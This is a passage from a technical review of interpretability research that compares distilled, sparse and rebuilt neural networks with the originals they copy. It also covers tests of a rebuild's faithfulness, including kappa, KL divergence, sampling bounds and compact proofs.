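The first result is the least surprising, since the training rewarded a high CKA, but it also held on new prompts. The increase was specific to the matched pairs, and CKA with other heads in the teacher's circuit stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The second result concerns the heads that fetch the answer, but covers only the three pairs in which this role was clearest in the teacher. The third is the best evidence because the loss did not include causal importance. Wadhwa and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each head affected the answer, and found that heads that mattered more in the teacher now tended to matter more in the student. The correlation was 0.55, so many differences between the circuits remain.

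These students were pretrained language models, not rebuilds from scratch, and they already scored 0.68 and 0.72 on entity tracking, far above chance. The method depends on this existing ability, because if a student couldn't do the task at all, removing a head would make no difference and there would be no basis for matching. Circuit distillation strengthens a weak mechanism that the student already has and steers it towards the teacher's version.

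### Matching where a model looks

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) also began with an identified mechanism but avoided matching individual heads. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, reads a hospital discharge summary and assigns diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It writes each code one token at a time, so each choice occurs at a known position. Saha Roy measured every head's effect at these positions by ablating it and by transplanting its output into a run on another patient's summary. Eight of the 1,600 heads accounted for much of the choice of a code's first letter. Ablating them removed 62% of the model's preference for the letter it wrote, and transplanting their outputs restored 67% of that preference in the other run.

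The student learned to write the teacher's reasoning and to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher did when it made a choice. Saha Roy averaged attention over 40 important heads in each model, giving more weight to heads with larger effects, so no student head had to imitate a particular teacher head.

The clearest effect was on choices between similar codes in SmolLM3-3B, a student from a different model family. Before training, transplanting the student's own top heads restored 42% of such a choice. Training on the reasoning alone raised this to 48 to 53%, and adding the attention loss raised it to 77%. This added gain disappeared when the loss used random positions or unselected teacher heads. In a second student, Qwen3-4B, the top heads already accounted for most of the choice, and the attention loss added less than three percentage points.

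The method concentrated a decision in fewer heads, where researchers can examine it more easily. The attention loss didn't measurably improve the coding, and Saha Roy doesn't claim to have copied the teacher's algorithm. Two models can attend to the same line of text and use it differently.

### What a student keeps when it learns only from outputs

Two studies of DistilGPT-2 suggest what happens to mechanisms when the training objective doesn't target them. DistilGPT-2 has six layers, half as many as GPT-2 small, and its developers trained it to reproduce GPT-2 small's output probabilities on ordinary text.

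In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how GPT-2 small and its student, DistilGPT-2, continue a series of numbers scattered among other words. Both can do this. The logit difference between the next number and the last one in the series is 6.1 in GPT-2 small and 3.8 in DistilGPT-2. Three of the heads they examined had a clear counterpart in the student, and one did not. The table shows how much of the logit difference each model lost without each head.

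| Role of the head | GPT-2 small | Loss | DistilGPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | 33% | layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the last token | layer 7, head 11 | 42% | layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Helps produce the next number | layer 9, head 1 | 35% | layer 4, head 1 | 78% |
| Attends to earlier, similar items | layer 1, head 5 | 28% | none found | – |

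Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more on each remaining head because it lacks backups. Part of the contrast comes from using percentages, since the student starts with a smaller logit difference. Removing the head that moves the numbers lowers the teacher's logit difference by about 2.5 and the student's by about 2.7. The other two heads still matter more in the student, by about 0.8 and 1.3 logits.

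Some MLP layers seem to have merged. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 both help produce the next number, and the student's layer-4 MLP resembles each of them, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 out of a maximum of 1. Another MLP, which pushed GPT-2 small towards repeating the last number, has no counterpart in the student, and losing it may have helped.

The student also relied more on single components in a larger pair, Llama 3.1-8B and a distilled model with half its layers. Removing one component reduced the logit difference by an average of 0.8% in the teacher and 2.2% in the student, even though the student was slightly better at the task.

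DistilGPT-2 did not retain GPT-2 small's ability to do IOI. Haskins and Adams measured a logit difference of −0.29, against 3.26 for GPT-2 small. The previous-token head they examined was almost unchanged, but the induction head was weaker, and the head most like a name mover attended much less to the correct name. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found that DistilGPT-2 chose the correct name only 35% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-2 small. Guessing would give 50%, so DistilGPT-2 must favour the repeated name. They suggest that it may prefer names it has seen more often, but they did not test this.

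Faumi and Sumanathilaka also examined prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a valid ending is a number above 32. DistilGPT-2 gave valid endings a total probability of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for GPT-2 small. Head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is important for this comparison between numbers. Head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 has nearly the same attention pattern, with a correlation of 0.945. They describe this as the student moving the mechanism into its shallower stack of layers, but acknowledge that they didn't verify the whole chain of steps.

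A simpler explanation for the matching head is that it started as a copy. DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2 small. All three surviving pairs in the table have the same head number in both models, which would be an unlikely coincidence with twelve heads per layer. Distillation therefore probably preserved these heads and did not have to create them.

This also complicates Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation for the loss of IOI. They suggest that a circuit survives if its important steps fit into the student's depth, and they count the name movers as missing because those heads are in layers 9 to 11 of the original model and the student has only six layers. But the comparison head that survived is also from layer 9, the same layer as the name mover that Haskins and Adams chose as the strongest. The loss may have more to do with the long chain of steps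 that the name movers depend on, though two circuits in one pair of models are too few to tell.

The loss of IOI is also hard to detect with general similarity measures. On ordinary stories, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found an average CKA of 0.92 between layers at the same relative depth. Haskins and Adams's alignment score, which combines the similarity of matched components with how closely their importance agrees, was 0.92 for IOI, even though the student fails that task. Most components matter little for IOI in either model, so their importance agrees, which raises the score.

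### Capacity and learning

Six layers are enough for at least a simplified version of IOI. The network that Gupta and colleagues trained has the same depth as DistilGPT-2 and a residual stream one-twelfth as wide, yet it carries out all three steps. DistilGPT-2's failure therefore can't be due to its depth alone, although the trained network's task is easier because it performs only one task from a simplified specification, while DistilGPT-2 has to predict ordinary text.

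The smaller network's success is equally limited as evidence about learning. Strict training made the network follow these steps, so its success shows that a network of this size can implement the mechanism, but not that it would develop the mechanism on its own.

Researchers can check what a small network learns without the extra loss by training the same architecture without it and measuring interchange accuracy. Geiger and colleagues ran this control, and the results differed by task. With ordinary training, their image network reached 88.8% interchange accuracy on its training images, probably because convolutional layers keep the corners of an image separate. BERT learned to answer perfectly from the extra examples, but its interchange accuracy was very low, so it solved the task another way.

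## Sparse models tied to a dense original, and parts cut out of it

Most of the rebuilds described so far began with a mechanism that was already known. Finding one is slow in an ordinary network because it is dense, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero and each neuron typically takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers have tried to get around this either by training a second network whose mechanisms are easier to read and linking it to the dense one, or by cutting the relevant part out of the dense network and running it alone.

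### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

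These models have few connections, but the team made them wider to compensate, so they still have many neurons. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the best dense ones.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do each task. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one coordinate and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges. The search, called pruning, fixed every deleted node at its average value over the training data and chose nodes to keep both the task loss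 and the circuit small. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

Individual weights are also easier to explain in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives readable rules that describe when a given weight matters. It finds such rules for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but for almost none in dense ones. These rules don't fully explain what the weights do.

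### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps.

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer write two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks in general. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
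2. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 looks for the first signal and copies the second. It uses the detector as its key and the type as its value, and its query is always the same. The copied value is positive inside double quotation marks and negative inside single ones, which decides the closing mark.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls these connections sufficient and necessary. The model can still do the task with all other nodes held at their averages, but it can't do the task without these connections. Gao and colleagues also tested part of the description in the full model. Fixing the head's query at a constant raised the loss on ordinary code by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did, so the query is close to constant in general.

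A second circuit, which decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, led to a more demanding test. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so its output is roughly

$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of open brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

A later head predicts two closing brackets if this signal is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail in two situations. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the signal until the list looks flat. The model made both mistakes, and they confirmed the second in the unpruned model. Few people would expect a model to miscount brackets because a list is long, so the second mistake is good evidence that the full model uses the averaging.

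### Bridges to a dense model

The circuits so far describe only the sparse models. To learn about a dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' activations. There is a bridge before each attention step and each MLP step. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which turns the dense model's residual stream at that point, $h^d_i$, into an estimate of the sparse model's, $h^s_i$, and a decoder $g_i$, which translates in the other direction.

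Besides the usual loss for predicting code, training uses three bridge losses. The first penalises inaccurate translation:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h^d_i),\,h^s_i\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h^s_i),\,h^d_i\big)$$

where NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the activations' size. The other two losses come from hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\ S_{\ge i}(f_i(h^d_i))\big), \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\ D_{\ge i}(g_i(h^s_i))\big)$$

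Here $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ are the remaining steps of the sparse and dense models, and $y^d$ is the dense model's normal output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Ideally, the hybrid runs would include every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the number of mixtures doubles with each layer, so Gao and colleagues trained only on runs that switch models once.

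The bridges allow researchers to make a change in the sparse model and carry it over to the dense one. Suppose the prompt contains a string with a double quotation mark. The researchers record the quote-type channel in the sparse model on this prompt, $x_t$ at token $t$, and on the same prompt with a single mark, $x'_t$. They then add to the dense model's activations

$$\Delta h_t = \alpha\,(x'_t - x_t)\,w$$

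where $w$ contains the bridge's weights from that channel to the dense model, adjusted for scale, and $\alpha$ sets the strength from 0 to 1.

Gao and colleagues tried this twice on the same four-layer dense model, each time with a different four-layer sparse model. In the first test, the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply with $\alpha$. The second test used a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. They gave the dense model the line "return True" and pushed the channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply. They describe the results as preliminary and the edits as at least partially successful.

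The bridge therefore found a direction in the dense model's activations that affects its choice of quotation mark. The dense model may still compute the quote type differently from the sparse one. The bridges connect the models only between steps, so the same attention step could reach a similar result in different ways in the two models. A direction fitted directly to the dense model's activations on single- and double-quoted strings might also steer it just as well. Comparing the two directions would show how much the sparse model adds.

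### Circuits that the full model does not use

The search for small circuits can produce misleading ones. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiments on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, as in the original experiments, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that the circuits didn't match what the full models were doing.

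The first came from a nonsense task. In the real task, the model continues "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

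The second sign was that the pruned circuit for the real task lacked a step. One head attends strongly to the name in the full model, but attends equally to every word in the pruned circuit. The circuit still works because pruning kept only value channels that are nearly inactive on words other than names, so the head no longer has to find the name.

Some nodes also changed their roles. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", one node in the pruned circuit tracks the gender of the first name and adjusts the score of "him". In the full model, that node's activation at the last word doesn't depend on the first name.

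The fourth test used the same kind of sentence, in which the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, where a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. The positional shortcuts that Kawata and colleagues studied arise in a similar way.

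Normalisation accounts for part of this, because only the relative size of each part of the residual stream affects the answer. Suppose the part that points towards the right answer has size 1 and everything else has size 10. Rescaling the total length to 1 makes the useful part about 0.10. If pruning cuts both to 0.5, the useful part is 0.71 after rescaling, even though it was halved before rescaling. When Drori forced the pruned models to use the full model's scaling, the circuits grew much larger. They also generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

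Gao and colleagues had already called their circuits "by no means maximally faithful". They found it much harder to pass a stricter test, which replaces each deleted node's value with values it takes on other texts. They defended using averages by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance far more often than they help. That is probably true of a deletion chosen at random, but pruning searches through a huge number of combinations and keeps the ones that help. Deleting the circuit from the full model doesn't solve this problem, because it can show that the circuit's nodes matter but not whether the search left out an important step, such as finding the name.

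The objection applies less directly to the published quotation and bracket circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits. He later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter, apparently from the OpenAI team, replied that zeros had generally given larger circuits in their own experiments, but praised the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning. Drori criticizes the pruning method, not sparse training. The bracket circuit also predicted mistakes in the full model, which is evidence that doesn't depend on pruning.

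Another commenter, who works on decomposing networks' weights, had seen similar problems in that work. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can delete important ones whose effects happen to cancel out. The commenter's remedy is to have an adversary delete whichever combination of the supposedly irrelevant nodes does the most damage. If two nodes seem irrelevant only because their effects cancel, the adversary can expose the error by deleting one and keeping the other.

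### Cutting a mechanism out of the original

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, used an adversary of this kind to extract parts of dense language models. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces and a remainder:

$$W' = \sum_i m_i\,U_iV_i^\top + m_\Delta\Big(W - \sum_i U_iV_i^\top\Big)$$

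Each piece detects one pattern, $V_i$, in its input and writes one pattern, $U_i$, to its output. The masks $m_i$ set how much of each piece stays on, and $m_\Delta$ does the same for the remainder. When every mask is 1, the pieces and the remainder add up to the original matrix.

Training alternates between the text that researchers want to explain (the target text) and ordinary text. On target text, an adversary may turn down the remainder and any pieces that a helper network has marked as unimportant for that input. The output must still stay close to the original's, with as few important pieces as possible. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on and can handle everything else. When training left out ordinary text, the pieces still reproduced the target outputs, but removing those pieces disrupted the model on unrelated text.

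The largest test was on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted 1,638 pieces from a four-layer transformer trained on a broad mix of text, using about 7% of the compute that an earlier team had spent decomposing the whole model into 9,972. They then ran a model made only of the CSS pieces and compared its predictions with the full model's. To give a sense of scale, the last column of the table shows $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, the probability that the CSS-only model would give to the next token if the full model were certain of it.

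| Text | KL divergence from the full model | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| CSS | about 0.6 | about 55% |
| Other programming languages | 2 or more | 14% or less |
| English | 2 or more | 14% or less |

On English, the CSS-only model tended to predict "the" repeatedly, and on Python it predicted "count". The pieces clearly contain something specific to CSS, but a divergence of 0.6 means they only roughly reproduce the full model's predictions.

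Many of the pieces also work on other text, so deleting all 1,638 would make the model worse at more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore picked out pieces that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these pieces one at a time made the model worse at CSS and didn't change its performance on other languages.

They also edited a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for two Python libraries. They chose two pairs of pieces in advance and swapped the output patterns within each pair. The edited model wrote "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, including in ordinary code, and its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training hadn't optimized the pieces to work after such a swap, so this is stronger evidence than the CSS comparison.

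A cut-out can still be incomplete if the model does the same job in two ways, because a method that looks for the fewest pieces may keep only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a symbol through either of two layers, and their method missed many of the duplicate pieces. They also looked for pieces whose removal hurts the cut-out but not the full model, which suggests that the full model has a backup the cut-out lacks. They found none for numpy and pandas, but some for CSS. A cut-out of the IOI circuit might likewise omit the backup name movers and still complete every sentence correctly.

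A cut-out is better evidence about the original than a retrained network is, because it consists of the original's own weights. Changing one of its pieces also changes the original, as the numpy swap shows, whereas a change to a separate network needs something like a bridge to transfer it. A cut-out has less freedom to develop a new mechanism than Adhikari's two-head network had, although Drori's results show that deleting parts can still create one.

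However, researchers can cut a working part out of a model without understanding how it works. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the CSS pieces without knowing how the model recognises that it is reading CSS, a question they leave to later research. Building a network from a specification tests the explanation as well as the parts. Researchers can also retrain such a network on different data, which they can't do with a piece of a finished model. Gao and Gao retrained theirs to learn when a gate forms.

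### A sparse model of children's stories

Nobody knows the true mechanism in a dense original, so researchers can't directly check whether a part cut out of it or a sparse model tied to it has captured that mechanism. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model whose basic parts are known. They trained the five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token contribute to the output.

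This is activation sparsity. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that it makes each feature active only occasionally, while weight sparsity limits how many features are connected. Activation sparsity seems to need a much smaller increase in model size than weight sparsity does. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that keeping the same loss while reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP layer only about 2.3 times as wide.

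The neurons are fairly easy to describe. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss and 50% for chance. Of the neurons the researchers examined by hand, one responds to planning verbs, another to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

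For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With only 11 MLP neurons left on, it kept 95% of that probability. Some of the 11 respond to words such as "something", others respond to hunger or to a named character, and the rest promote "eat". Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. On 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. But the researchers chose each circuit for its success on a single prompt and set the other neurons to zero, so Drori's objection applies here too. The attention heads also kept running, so the 11 neurons don't fully explain how the model reaches "eat".

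The known neurons are more useful for testing what a rebuild recovers. Korznikov and colleagues trained two kinds of sparse network to imitate one MLP layer. A transcoder learned the layer's computation by predicting its output from its input, while a sparse autoencoder learned only to reconstruct the output. They then compared the patterns each network had learned to write with those the real neurons write, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In this model, the transcoder recovered the neurons better, averaging 0.71 to the autoencoder's 0.47.

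They also compressed the layer into a dense one with 1,024 neurons. Each original neuron's role was concentrated in about 20 new neurons, but each new neuron combined the roles of about 150 original ones. One new neuron mixed body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Weight-sparse training aims to avoid this kind of mixing. However, the layer was sparse to begin with, so the experiment can't show that ordinary dense models are compressed versions of sparse ones.

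The model's size and training data limit what it can represent. Its neurons represent surface grammar, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. Korznikov and colleagues consider abstract reasoning, world knowledge and long-range dependencies beyond a model of this scale, so a mechanism that takes any of these as input would lack its input in this model.

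## Testing whether the rebuild behaves like the original

The simplest test is to compare the rebuild's accuracy with the original's on the same task, but two models with the same accuracy can give different answers. Suppose each is right on 90% of the items. If they fail on the same items, they are both right or both wrong on every item. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, a total of 82%. If they never fail on the same item, they are both right on 80% and never both wrong.

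An overlap of 82% between two such models is therefore what chance would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image-recognition networks with people, corrects the overlap for chance with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models with 90% accuracy, kappa takes these values:

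| Both right or both wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 80% | −0.11 |
| 82% | 0 |
| 91% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 |

In an example with 160 line drawings, networks that scored higher on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, did not match people more closely in which drawings they got right.

*Beyond accuracy* treats a kappa of zero as a sign of independent strategies and a positive kappa as a sign of similar ones. Reading a positive kappa this way is risky for a rebuild, because some items are hard for almost any model. Two networks might both fail on long sentences with several names, but for different reasons. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each model gives. If GPT-2 small continues an IOI sentence with "the" and the rebuild continues it with "John", they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

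If the original makes mistakes and the rebuild makes none, kappa is always zero. An IOI network that always gives the correct name would therefore agree with GPT-2 small exactly as often as chance predicts. Such a network may carry out the described mechanism perfectly, but it can't help explain why GPT-2 small sometimes fails.

### Comparing probabilities

Researchers can also compare the probabilities that two language models give to every possible next token. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to train their bridges between sparse and dense models. If the original gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the rebuild gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

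$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the original gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. The table compares the original with two invented rebuilds and uses natural logarithms.

| Rebuild | Mary | John | KL from original to rebuild | KL from rebuild to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
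| Overconfident | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Both rebuilds prefer "Mary", so comparing top answers would show no difference from the original. The formula above gives the overconfident rebuild the worse score, because that rebuild almost rules out a token that the original would choose one time in ten. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives the hesitant rebuild the worse score, so researchers have to report which direction they used.

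Researchers also need to report more than the average divergence. If the divergence is 0 on 999 prompts and 5 on the last one, the average is only 0.005, even though the models behave very differently on that last prompt.

No fixed amount of divergence counts as a match in every case. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) suggest KL divergence as one possible measure of the information an explanation loses, and let the user decide how much loss to accept. They also define faithfulness relative to a particular distribution of inputs, so a rebuild that is faithful on one kind of text may not be faithful on another. They treat agreement on inner steps as a separate, stricter requirement.

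### What a sample can establish

Researchers can rarely test every input, so they test a sample. If two models disagree on a fraction $p$ of all inputs, the probability of finding no disagreement in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the rebuild and the original never disagree in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, at least one disagreement would have turned up more than 95% of the time. To get the bound down to one in a million, researchers would need about three million trials without a disagreement. Five disagreements in 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1%.

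The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Goworek and colleagues tested Python versions of a Breakout network, and these matched the network's moves in all 49,189 game states. If those states were independent, the bound would be about 0.006%. But successive moments in a game are nearly identical, so unless every state came from a separate game, the test provided less information than 49,189 independent trials would.

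Sentences built from templates raise a similar problem. If a rebuild matches GPT-2 small on 1,000 random sentences from the 15 IOI templates of Wang and colleagues, the 0.3% bound holds for sentences from those templates. Someone interested in IOI sentences in general might treat the templates as a sample of 15 sentence forms. If the models tend to agree or disagree on a whole template at once, the test has effectively only 15 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 18%. Even that bound assumes the researchers chose the templates at random, which they didn't.

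The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. A rebuild could pass all 1,000 trials and still fail on every sentence with a third name, and testing more sentences from the same templates would not reveal that failure.

### Inputs unlike the training data

One reason to understand a model is to predict what it will do in new situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models are still accurate stand-ins for the originals on unfamiliar inputs. They simplified the attention heads of small transformers in three ways:

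- They reduced the query and key vectors to a few dimensions with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most.
- They sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all of a head's attention to the token with the highest score.

They fitted the dimensions and clusters to 1,000 training sequences, whereas the third simplification needed no data.

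The main task was to close nested brackets of 20 types in the right order. The original model was a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on sequences nested up to ten deep. Its first layer computes the depth at each position, and its second uses the depth to find the most recent bracket still open. The original model was almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting.

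When the researchers reduced the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements from training with different bracket types. On new arrangements, it made many mistakes that the original did not. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed on harder sequences.

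The version that gives all its attention to one token matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but also attends to others, which can lead to a wrong answer. A researcher who tested only the simplified model would have missed this weakness.

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and compared the result with the original model on cases the original got right. The simplified models agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because brackets in real code come with other clues.

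The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. This head seems to be an induction head, so even a well-understood mechanism may depend on details that a simplified version leaves out.

One possible cause is that the researchers fitted the simplifications to training data. Fitting them to more varied inputs might help, but a feature that is faint in the activations can still be essential for unusual inputs. A rebuild trained from scratch keeps none of the original's weights, whereas these simplified models kept all but the parts that were simplified, so there is even less reason to assume that the rebuild will match the original on unfamiliar inputs.

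More recent research has replaced attention patterns in much larger models. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict where a head will attend from the text alone. They scored each program by comparing the head's attention $A$ with the program's prediction $\hat{A}$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

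If a head divides its attention 70:30 between two tokens and the program gives it all to the first, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. On short children's stories, the best program for each head scored 69% on average in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of some heads, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. On the same kind of stories, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. They also tested the models on unfamiliar inputs, using six sets of multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, and found that replacing up to 30 or 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy.

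The questions were a weak test, so this result is only weak evidence that the programs succeeded where Friedman and colleagues found failures. Deleting the same heads was about as harmless as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 small and about a third in TinyLlama, so up to those points the test can't show that the programs are right. Hayes and colleagues think many of the heads they replaced first are attention sinks, which contribute little. They also measured accuracy on the questions, which could stay the same even if the edited model got different questions right.

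### Proving a result for every input

Researchers can try to prove how a model behaves on every input instead of relying on a sample. If there are few possible inputs, they can run them all. Adhikari's minimal IOI network has only 60, though it saw all of them in training. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, so longer inputs require a shortcut.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network's mechanism provides a proof of its performance. They trained 151 transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer with one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 weights in total. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

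The networks find the largest number by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of one multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4. If the input contains one 20 and three 19s, the 20 receives about 53% of the attention and the 19s share the rest, so the networks still output 20.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the brute-force proof runs the network on all of them. A shorter proof uses only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the input 5, 9, 20, 3, it checks inputs such as 5, 5, 20, 3 and 9, 9, 20, 3. Gross and colleagues showed that the network must be right on an input if it is right on all the simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and contain only numbers from the original. Roughly speaking, a mixture of other numbers can't push the network further toward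 a wrong answer than repeating the worst of them would.

A still shorter proof uses a pattern in the attention scores. In the trained networks, the score depends mainly on the number that receives attention and hardly at all on the last number in the input, from which the network makes its prediction. A list of 64 scores plus a small correction therefore describes nearly all of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores in the full table. The proof can then treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

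| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the shorter proofs use worst-case values for anything they don't calculate exactly. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces each unexplained part with whatever value would harm performance most. A researcher who can explain more of the network can rely less on these worst-case values.

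Suppose one part of a network adds 0 to the correct answer's lead when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even, and another part does the opposite. The lead is always 10. But a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee a lead of only 0, because it treats the number as odd for one part and even for the other. A researcher who knows that both contributions depend on the same number can add them before taking the worst case and get the exact lead. Gross and colleagues used a similar trick, and without it the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

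The proofs can also be used to grade an explanation. A proof that relies on the list of 64 scores gave tighter guarantees for networks whose scores fit the list better. In the clearest case, the quality of the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because inaccurate explanations give loose guarantees and complicated ones need long proofs. It lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as having used it since.

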